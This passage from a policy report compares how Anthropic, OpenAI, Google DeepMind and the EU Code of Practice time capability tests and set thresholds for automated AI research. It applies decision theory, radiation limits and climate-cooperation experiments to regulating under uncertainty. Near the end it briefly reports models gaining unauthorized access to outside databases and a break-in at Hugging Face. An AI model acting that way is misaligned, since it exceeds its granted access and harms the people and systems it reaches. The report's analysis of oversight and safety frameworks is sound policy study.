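Version 3 also replaced preset levels of safeguards with safety arguments. Anthropic prefers arguments because nobody can yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. It recommends that, at each threshold, every leading developer make a strong case that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It does not promise to meet all these recommendations alone, and it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

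A safety argument can draw on many kinds of evidence, so it depends less on how smoothly any one measure improves. However, the policy allows an early argument that a model poses little risk of sabotage to rest mainly on what the model cannot do. That argument holds only until the model gains the ability. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for its analysis of misaligned models is that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Less than two years earlier, the company had based its confidence on smooth improvement.

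Version 3 provides fewer early warnings than the policy it replaced. Under version 2.2, Anthropic checked whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model passed, Anthropic would have tested whether it could replace an entry-level researcher and, beyond that, dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3 kept only the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint would have been obsolete by now, given METR's latest time horizons, but Anthropic did not replace it, although it concedes in the policy that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

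Version 3 also sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 had none, but in it Anthropic promised to keep assessing cyber abilities. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now consider such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The omission is still awkward, because results on the UK institute's simulated networks are the clearest recent case of an ability arriving sooner than evaluators expected.

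### A threshold for the pace of progress

Most capability thresholds describe something a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can also depend on how fast models are improving. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the company considers the threshold met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
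- AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is automating research.

For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI abilities to improve at double the normal rate, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

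Doubling the rate of progress does much more than double the yearly gain in effective compute. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and training methods that are three times as efficient, so effective compute rises by

3 × 3 = 9 times.

At double the rate, two such years fit into one, and effective compute rises by

9 × 9 = 81 times.

In six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the normal pace and ninefold at the doubled pace. The 2023 policy would have required a new test after fourfold growth. If Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports six months apart, the models can therefore change most between reports at the doubled pace, which is the situation the threshold describes.

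The criterion of replacing the whole research staff gives little warning for a different reason. It is all-or-nothing, like exact-match scoring in arithmetic. Models could do 95% of the researchers' work and still not meet it, and one more improvement might then let them do the rest. The share of research tasks that models complete without help would rise earlier and more gradually.

Anthropic has also decided that heavy use of AI in research is not enough to meet the threshold. Suppose that progress from people and added computing power slows from ninefold to threefold a year, while AI contributes another threefold. Total progress is still ninefold, and AI accounts for half of it, measured in the same way as the doubling. This does not meet the threshold because total progress has not sped up. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The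 threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, not to measure how much a company depends on its models.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold more than once. The test in Version 3.0 was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling progress itself, which may take far more than twice the research effort. In July it added the rule about constant or slowing progress and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July wording was still in place in mid-November.

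### When did Anthropic cross it?

Anthropic's own statements show how hard it is to notice an acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces them through successive versions of the company's share prospectus. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

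The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months earlier. Its August Risk Report estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that the factor was 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that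 the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

No available method can tell 1.97 from 2, and METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 extended well below and well above the threshold. Any threshold on a rate is hard to apply, because an evaluator can test one model's abilities in a week but needs several models over many months to learn how fast they are improving. A few months' delay matters little if the acceleration is gradual, but if it is abrupt, much of it may be over before the trend is clear.

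The words "observe or expect" in the policy partly solve this, since they allow Anthropic to act before the data are conclusive. But how well this works depends on the accuracy of Anthropic's forecast, and the best-known recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner adds that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that the prospectus does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind or when it expected them.

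A threshold on pace is also hard to combine with duties that apply to individual models. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has now met the threshold as a company without naming any model that crosses it, so it is unclear when this duty begins.

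The November decision does support one argument for the new policy. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the old rules discouraged it from declaring a threshold reached, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to security, monitoring and testing projects, not to a pause. Anthropic then declared the threshold met while the evidence was still ambiguous. Less demanding consequences may make a company more willing to warn early, but they also make the warning less useful as protection.

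### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also started with multiples of effective compute and later gave them up. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Three companies building similar models chose twofold, fourfold and sixfold steps, which suggests the figures were largely guesswork.

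Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, ties testing to deployment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and major changes in how people can use an existing model. It also covers minor updates and distilled models if their abilities have increased unexpectedly. This suits abrupt progress better than testing at each step up in compute, because a jump between two releases does no harm to the public if tests detect it before the second release.

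OpenAI begins with automated tests. If a model scores above a preset "indicator threshold", it may have reached a capability threshold, and experts investigate further. The framework does not require a fixed distance between the two thresholds. The indicator threshold therefore mainly selects models for closer study, and it may give no warning before a model reaches the capability threshold.

Testing before release can still come too late for a model that a company already uses internally, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI's framework covers agents used solely inside the company, but only if they represent a substantial increase in capability, so here too somebody has to notice the increase first. The framework requires safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development as well at the "Critical" level.

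OpenAI defines its thresholds for automated research differently from Anthropic. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can do research better than the best human scientists, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. If progress speeds up gradually, a company would reach Anthropic's doubling well before OpenAI's fivefold speedup, though OpenAI's High level provides an earlier warning. Because the pace must last several months, the fivefold test can only confirm an acceleration that is well underway, and OpenAI itself calls the test a lagging indicator.

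Google DeepMind's framework has the most explicit link between an alert and the next test. Since version 2, from February 2025, the company has tested its most powerful models regularly, without promising a particular interval. It sets an alert threshold to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The longer the gap between tests, the lower this threshold should be. To set it, evaluators have to predict how much the model could improve during that gap. They can estimate this from past gains if abilities grow smoothly, but if an ability can appear all at once, a model below any threshold above zero could still reach the dangerous level before the next tests.

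Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, extended safety reviews from public releases to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Like Anthropic's 30-day rule, this change addresses the danger that a model could affect its successors before any customer has used it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns many ideas from these company frameworks into a common set of expectations. Developers can choose to sign the code and follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

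Under this chapter, a company divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company describes in advance which safeguards it would need at each tier. It carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. For its most capable models, it normally updates its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months.

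Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. The trigger points can be based on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, or how much computation the model uses to answer. The code therefore leaves open whether abilities grow smoothly or abruptly. A company can set its trigger points close together if it expects jumps, or further apart if it expects smooth growth, provided it can defend the choice to the regulator.

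The code also requires a safety margin but gives no figure. A company must allow for improvements after the assessment, for abilities that the tests failed to draw out, and for safeguards that people might get around. It should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If companies take this seriously, they should widen their margins when past forecasts have repeatedly been too low.

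The code's most demanding assumption is that companies can forecast their models' progress. For each risk, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. These forecasts are very hard to make because the next tier may involve an ability that no model has yet shown, so an honest company might have to give a range of several years. Even so, the estimates would let the regulator compare companies' expectations with what happened, which outsiders can't do while the forecasts stay private.

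### The assumptions compared

| Framework | When testing or analysis is due | Safety margin | What it assumes about abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute | A dangerous ability gives signs at a sixth of the dangerous scale |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Fourfold rise or six months of later improvements | No fixed figure; informal forecasts | Evaluators can predict gains until the next test |
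| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk Report every three to six months; extra analysis for "significantly more capable" models | None stated | The pace is fairly steady, and staff notice any jump |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Each frontier release; major internal agents; unexpected gains | Indicator threshold at no fixed distance | Tests before release will reveal a jump |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | Regular tests, with no fixed interval | Alert threshold meant to last until the next test | Evaluators can predict gains until the next test |
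| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Full assessment before release; lighter tests at points the company chooses | Required, with no figure | Companies can estimate when they will pass the next tier |

Anthropic's 2023 policy was the most rigid of these, but its two triggers for testing made up for each other's weaknesses. The calendar trigger caught improvements not reflected in effective compute, and the compute trigger brought tests forward when models grew faster than usual. Version 3.4 keeps a calendar and adds human judgment, but it no longer has an automatic trigger that brings tests forward when progress speeds up.

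## How should a rule-maker choose while the science is unsettled?

A regulator cannot run the experiments that would show whether dangerous abilities appear abruptly, and the researchers who have tried expect no quick answer for the largest models. Meanwhile, some rule always applies, even if it is just the existing one. Decision theorists have developed several methods for choosing a policy under this kind of uncertainty. The methods differ mainly in how much the regulator needs to know about the odds, and they can recommend different rules.

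### Three rules compared

Suppose a regulator is considering three rules. Under the first, it acts only when a model has demonstrated a dangerous ability. The second requires full safeguards for every model above a compute threshold, whatever its test results. The third, a layered rule, combines light duties above a compute threshold, regular testing and some safeguards that don't depend on test results. The losses in this table are invented for illustration. They put damage from accidents and attacks on the same scale as the burden of unnecessary safeguards and delayed benefits.

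| Rule | Loss if progress is smooth | Loss if progress is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on demonstrated danger | 10 | 100 |
| Full safeguards above a compute threshold | 40 | 40 |
| Layered rule | 20 | 45 |

The first rule works well only if early signs leave the regulator time to respond. Full safeguards impose a loss of 40 points whether progress is smooth or abrupt. The layered rule imposes a loss of 20 points and has a three-in-four chance of containing a jump in abilities. A jump that gets through does 100 points of damage, so abrupt progress adds 25 points to the layered rule's expected loss.

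The standard method is to minimize *expected loss*, which weights each outcome by its probability. If p is the probability that progress is abrupt, the expected losses are:

- 10 + 90p for acting only on demonstrated danger;
- 40 for full safeguards;
- 20 + 25p for the layered rule.

The layered rule has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 15% and 80%. Below 15% the regulator should wait for demonstrated danger, and above 80% it should require full safeguards.

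This method's weakness is that nobody has a well-founded value for p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make a similar complaint about attempts to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, writing that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). But in this example, the regulator does not need an exact figure. Two advisers who put p at 25% and 70% disagree strongly about the science but should still choose the same rule.

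*Minimax regret* needs no probabilities. Regret is the loss from the rule the regulator chose minus the loss from the rule that would have been best in hindsight. The lowest possible loss is 10 if progress is smooth and 40 if it is abrupt.

| Rule | Regret if smooth | Regret if abrupt | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on demonstrated danger | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Full safeguards above a compute threshold | 30 | 0 | 30 |
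| Layered rule | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The regulator picks the layered rule because it has the smallest maximum regret. In each case some other rule does better, but not by much.

This method is flawed because its answer can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes banning all further training, with a loss of 200 if progress is smooth and 5 if it is abrupt. The ban has a maximum regret of 190, so the regulator rejects it. But adding it to the list reduces the lowest possible loss under abrupt progress from 40 to 5. The maximum regret is now 40 for the layered rule and 35 for full safeguards, so by this method the regulator should switch to full safeguards, although neither rule has changed. A lobbyist could therefore influence the choice by adding an extreme proposal.

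The *precautionary principle* has several versions, some stricter than others. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a mild one, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That counts against waiting for demonstrated danger but does not help the regulator choose between full safeguards and the layered rule. Under a stricter version, the regulator should choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss is 100 for waiting, 40 for full safeguards and 45 for the layered rule, so the regulator should require full safeguards. Compared with the layered rule, the loss from full safeguards is 20 points higher if progress is smooth and 5 points lower if it is abrupt, so the choice makes sense only for someone who is at least 80% sure of abrupt progress.

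### When the layered rule is the wrong choice

The layered rule wins because of the numbers in the example, and plausible changes to them reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Rule with the smallest maximum regret | When the layered rule has the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Layered rule (10) | p between 15% and 80% |
| Layered rule contains 45% of jumps, not 75% | Full safeguards (30) | p between 29% and 36% |
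| Full safeguards cost 15, not 40 | Full safeguards (5) | Never |
| Compute threshold misses one jump in four | Layered rule (10) | p above 15% |
| An uncontained jump costs 1,000, not 100 | Full safeguards (30) | p between 1% and 8% |
| An uncontained jump costs 30, not 100 | Act only on demonstrated danger (2.5) | p above 80% |

The choice depends most on how bad a disaster could be. Someone who thinks an uncontained jump could be ten times as bad as the example assumes should want full safeguards even if abrupt progress is fairly unlikely, but someone who thinks society would recover quickly should usually wait. Many disputes that seem to be about emergence may be about the size of the possible harm, which experiments on scaling won't settle.

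Full safeguards also look better in the original example than they would in practice, because the example assumes that the compute threshold catches every dangerous model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than California's threshold. If such a threshold misses one jump in four, full safeguards lead to a loss of 65 under abrupt progress, and the layered rule is better whether progress is abrupt or smooth.

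Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, developed *robust decision-making* for problems with many such uncertainties. Analysts start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They revise the policy to handle those conditions, test it again, and show decision-makers the trade-offs that remain. The decision-makers have to agree on which failures are plausible enough to guard against, but not on how likely each future is.

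In the example, the analysts would vary the share of jumps that the layered rule contains. If the rule contains at least half, its maximum regret is no greater than that of full safeguards. If it contains 40% or less, it doesn't have the lowest expected loss at any value of p. The regulator can therefore ask whether its tests and safeguards would contain at least half of the jumps that worry it. This question is hard, but it is easier to investigate than whether progress is abrupt in general, because evaluators can plant a hidden ability in a model and see whether the tests find it.

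The analysts would also add futures that the two columns leave out. In one important case, progress is smooth but much faster than anyone forecast, as METR's time horizons have been. A rule that relies on early signs would then fail even without a jump, because the regulator would see the signs but run out of time to act. The analysts still cannot simulate a failure that none of them has thought of.

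### What waiting is worth

A regulator might also postpone the choice until researchers know more. Suppose p is 40%. The layered rule is then the best choice, with an expected loss of 30. If the regulator could learn the truth first, it would wait for demonstrated danger in the smooth case and require full safeguards in the abrupt case, for an expected loss of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22.

Perfect information is therefore worth at most 8 points. Suppose that getting it takes a year, and that if progress is abrupt, there is a one-in-four chance that the damaging jump happens during that year. The loss in that case is 100 instead of 40, which adds 0.4 × 0.25 × 60 = 6 points to the expected loss. Waiting still gains 2 points if the year's research is certain to settle the question. If the research has only an even chance of settling it, and the regulator otherwise adopts the layered rule a year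 late, the expected loss is about 32, and the regulator would do better to act at once.

The general dispute over emergence has lasted since 2022, so it is optimistic to assume an even chance of settling it within a year. A regulator could have more reason to wait for the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a particular test reliably detects a model's ability to help build a weapon.

Irreversibility can be a reason either to wait or to act early. A legislature has more reason to wait if it cannot easily repeal a bad rule. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, which is a reason to act before the release.

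Waiting also produces information only if somebody collects it, and the obstacles to collecting it don't disappear with time. Bengio and colleagues trace their "evidence dilemma" partly to gaps in the science and partly to secrecy and competition. Developers know how they trained their models and what went wrong in testing, but they disclose little of it. Independent researchers can't repeat the work because the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't.

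### How much evidence should a rule need?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for demanding strong evidence. The 17 researchers were responding to the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, because major legislation could do more harm than good if the risks aren't clearly understood. They wanted studies of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also found no solid evidence for the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the US executive order then in force.

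Their priorities included more transparency from developers, early-warning tests in laboratories, and reports of real-world misuse. They also proposed that researchers and officials agree in advance how to respond to particular findings. That could help with the dispute over abruptness, because people who disagree about whether to expect sudden jumps may still agree on what to do if a model passes a certain test.

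Casper and colleagues worry that calls for evidence can lead to delay. They note that in 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that opponents of climate policy later used similar language. They also criticize Bommasani and colleagues, whose paper left out five authors' ties to technology companies and later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also draws lessons from tobacco and oil companies that misrepresented evidence, but cautions that AI companies may not share their motives.

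A better argument for acting on incomplete evidence is that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to publish, and Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and nine successes in a row are not strong evidence against even a one-in-four failure rate. If abilities appear abruptly, a safe record with weaker models is even less evidence that stronger models will be safe.

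Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the package. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government AI institute.

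This also changes how accurate a compute threshold needs to be. If crossing it only means registering a model, a misplaced threshold creates some extra paperwork, which Casper and colleagues call practically negligible. That is convincing for registration but less so for an independent risk assessment, which can take skilled people weeks and require access to valuable secrets. Companies also fear that the information collected will later justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

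A more serious limitation is that, if progress is abrupt, a developer could register its model, assess it honestly, find nothing dangerous and still release something harmful. Process rules alone would therefore leave a regulator close to the first row of the example, although they would help it notice the danger sooner.

The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues want more disclosure and monitoring, and Casper and colleagues accept that some restrictions should wait. Bommasani was later a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which counts modeling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence. The report notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. California's SB 53 then wrote much of what the two sides agree on into law. They still disagree about whether governments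 should require costly safeguards before anyone has demonstrated the danger.

By November 2026, about two years after the SB 1047 veto, Singer, Bateman and colleagues could describe once-hypothetical risks as documented, because models had found unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. People who favored waiting can point out that this evidence came from break-ins, not a catastrophe. Those who favored acting early can reply that nobody chose how serious the first incidents would be, and that California's law did not cover the incident at Hugging Face.

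### The risks of precaution

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Holding back a new drug can lead to deaths, and so can approving it. A principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm forbids both. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that people find the principle useful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

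The objection applies directly to AI. A model that can find flaws in software can help a criminal break into a hospital's network, but it can also help the hospital fix the flaws first. A rule that delays the model prevents some attacks but leaves other weaknesses open for longer. In the example, the 40 points for full safeguards include the harm from such delays. Omitting that harm would bias the choice toward precaution, just as ignoring unlikely disasters would bias it toward waiting.

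Early rules can also last longer than the reasons for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the internet as an example of how early decisions persist. Engineers wrote its first protocols for a small, trusted community, and their choices left security weaknesses that later users could not easily remove. The report concludes that policymakers should consider safety early. But a law built around the wrong measure of danger may be just as hard to undo.

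Sunstein supports a narrower form of precaution for potentially catastrophic risks, with attention to what the precautions cost. On that view, an AI regulator should compare the worst outcomes of acting with those of not acting. It would have most reason to adopt safeguards where the possible harm is extreme and nobody can estimate its probability.

### Radiation limits and the no-threshold model

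Regulators of nuclear power and medical radiation have worked for decades with a disputed curve relating dose to harm. High doses of radiation damage DNA and cause cancer. The effect of low doses is much harder to separate from other causes (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). Suppose 20% of people would die of cancer without the exposure, and a low dose raises this to 20.1%. Among 10,000 exposed people, the dose would add 10 deaths to an expected 2,000, but chance alone would typically move the total by about 40.

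The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fills this gap with the *linear no-threshold model*. It draws a straight line from the known harm at high doses down to zero, so that half the dose carries half the extra risk and no dose is completely safe. Critics of the model think very low doses may do no harm. For about 50 years the NRC combined a maximum dose with a rule known as ALARA, which required operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" below that maximum. Each further reduction prevents some cancers if the straight line is right, but if there is a safe dose, any reduction below it is wasted.

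In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, which the order described as "predicated on" the model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The order also said the model lacked a "sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reports. The NRC's proposal, published in July 2026, would drop ALARA but keep the model and the existing dose limits for workers and the public. The model would apply more narrowly, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*.

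*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that operators would have to take specified precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit, instead of following ALARA. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA from its own rules. The NRC took public comments until August 31 and, according to AIP, planned to issue final rules in November.

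The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was only "removing the ambiguity". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind the model and weakened the protection anyway. Both statements can be true, because the straight-line model implies that a lower dose is safer but doesn't determine how much money a small reduction is worth. Similarly, proof that AI abilities grow smoothly would not determine how large a safety margin a regulator should require.

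The review also suggests that open-ended duties are easier to attack than numerical limits. The proposal keeps the dose limits and drops the duty that depended on the word "reasonably". Anthropic's trigger for new analysis, a model that is "significantly more capable", also depends on judgment. A legislature that wrote such a phrase into law could expect companies to make the same complaint about ambiguity.

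But an AI regulator cannot simply copy the method. A given dose of radiation has roughly the same effect on the body as it did 50 years ago, while developers get much more ability from 10²⁵ operations than they did two years ago. Radiation scientists also extend the line down toward zero from high doses known to cause harm, whereas AI forecasters have to extend theirs up from models that people have studied to stronger ones that nobody has built. And low doses of radiation cause scattered cancers, so a somewhat mistaken limit leads to somewhat more or fewer deaths. A single AI model could cause a very large disaster, which makes an average much less reassuring.

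### Climate thresholds and cooperation

The decision rules so far assume one regulator that can impose its choice. When several governments or companies must hold back together, uncertainty about where danger begins creates a further problem. Barrett and Dannenberg studied this problem with 500 students in groups of ten in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

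Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost €15. The students announced nonbinding pledges before buying. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be any value in a range centered on 150.

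A selfish player's decision depends on the width of that range. An expensive chip has a net cost of €0.95 to its buyer. If the range is R chips wide and the group's total is already within it, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Buying it pays only if

15/R > 0.95, or R < 15.8.

The theory therefore predicts that groups can cooperate when the range is 10 chips wide but not when it is 20, even though full cooperation would benefit the group as a whole in every version.

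| Threshold (chips) | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping catastrophe. An uncertainty of only 7% on either side of 150 was enough to end effective cooperation. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, a 2012 paper by the same researchers, reports in its abstract that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect.

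An early warning might help by narrowing the range where the threshold could lie. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this in a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. At first, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation, and it did not reliably prevent catastrophe. But the paper cites earlier work in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

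Forecasts of AI abilities are much less precise than the warnings in these games. Even a successful forecast by Snell and colleagues could be wrong by almost a factor of three in compute. If countries agreed to stop short of a dangerous ability, each might hope that the danger was still some way off and train one more model. Fear of a jump would then do little to keep them in the agreement. But cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the stakes are higher. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a catastrophe ten times as damaging would support cooperation over a range of uncertainty ten times as wide, so governments that believed AI could cause an extreme disaster might cooperate despite great uncertainty.

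The comparison is weaker in other respects. Climate damage depends on everyone's total emissions, so one country's extra effort can make up for another's failure. With AI, a single developer can cross the dangerous point, however careful the others are. The games also didn't reward students for approaching the threshold, while a company that trains the most capable model may win customers and investors. That would make voluntary restraint harder for companies than it was for the students. But only a few companies can train the largest models, and they are easier to monitor than the emissions of a whole economy.

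Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries need a penalty they control. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which backs its limits with trade restrictions. A national regulator can already fine a developer that skips a required test, even if nobody knows where the danger begins. Voluntary commitments between companies have no comparable penalty, and neither would a treaty unless its members wrote one in.

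## How should a compute threshold be designed?

The layered rule in the last section uses a compute threshold only to decide which models get light duties and regular testing. Compute works for this purpose whether abilities appear smoothly or abruptly. It can't show that a model is safe in either case, because a model below the threshold may still have a dangerous ability, and better training methods make that more likely over time.

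Cohere contrasts compute with measures such as low birth weight, where good evidence links the number to the harm. Even so, a low birth weight only prompts doctors to examine a baby more closely, and a normal weight does not rule out illness. A compute threshold can work the same way, as a reason to examine a model more closely.

How low the threshold should be depends on what happens to the models above it. A precaution is worth its cost if

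chance that a model is dangerous > cost of the precaution / harm it would prevent.

Suppose that testing a model costs $1 million and that catching a dangerous one prevents $1 billion in damage. Testing is worth the money if more than one model in 1,000 is dangerous, or one in 500 if the tests miss half the dangerous ones. Full safeguards that cost $100 million per model and prevent the same damage are worth the money only if more than one model in ten is dangerous. A regulator can therefore defend a low threshold for testing without believing that most of the models above it are dangerous.

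*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly advises policymakers to decide what they want a policy to achieve before they choose a threshold for it. It treats disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting as separate policies. It also advises policymakers to be ready to replace the measure itself, not just the threshold's value, as technology changes. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, praised the draft for recognizing that different policies need different criteria for whom they cover.

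When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, but measured ability fails the first because developers can't test a model before it exists.

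A hypothetical case helps compare the main designs. A large developer has trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and plans to release it in December 2026. The model breaks into computer networks better than any earlier model but is unremarkable at everything else. The developer earns $2 billion a year from AI and spends $3 billion on AI research. California's current threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover this model.

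### A low threshold, with heavier duties set by results

In the simplest design, every developer that trains a model above a low threshold, say 10²⁵ operations, must report it and test it for a few dangerous abilities. The results determine whether the developer must do anything more. The imagined model is six times over the threshold, so its developer has to test it, and because of the cyber results, the developer takes on heavier duties.

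The cost of testing depends on how many models the threshold covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. At $1 million each, testing them would cost about $100 million to $300 million. The industry can afford that, but it may find it harder to hire enough skilled testers.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) calls the burden on harmless models a "compliance tax". It cites an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed even the higher 10²⁶ threshold by 2030, although legislators meant to cover only a handful. This objection is reasonable if developers who cross the threshold must undergo audits and adopt a full safety framework, but weaker if they only have to run a short set of tests that clears most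 models within days.

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether a law should evaluate a system's actual risks instead of relying on compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that compute thresholds are the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. Evaluating actual risks takes work, and without a filter such as compute, either every developer has to do it or an official has to choose who does.

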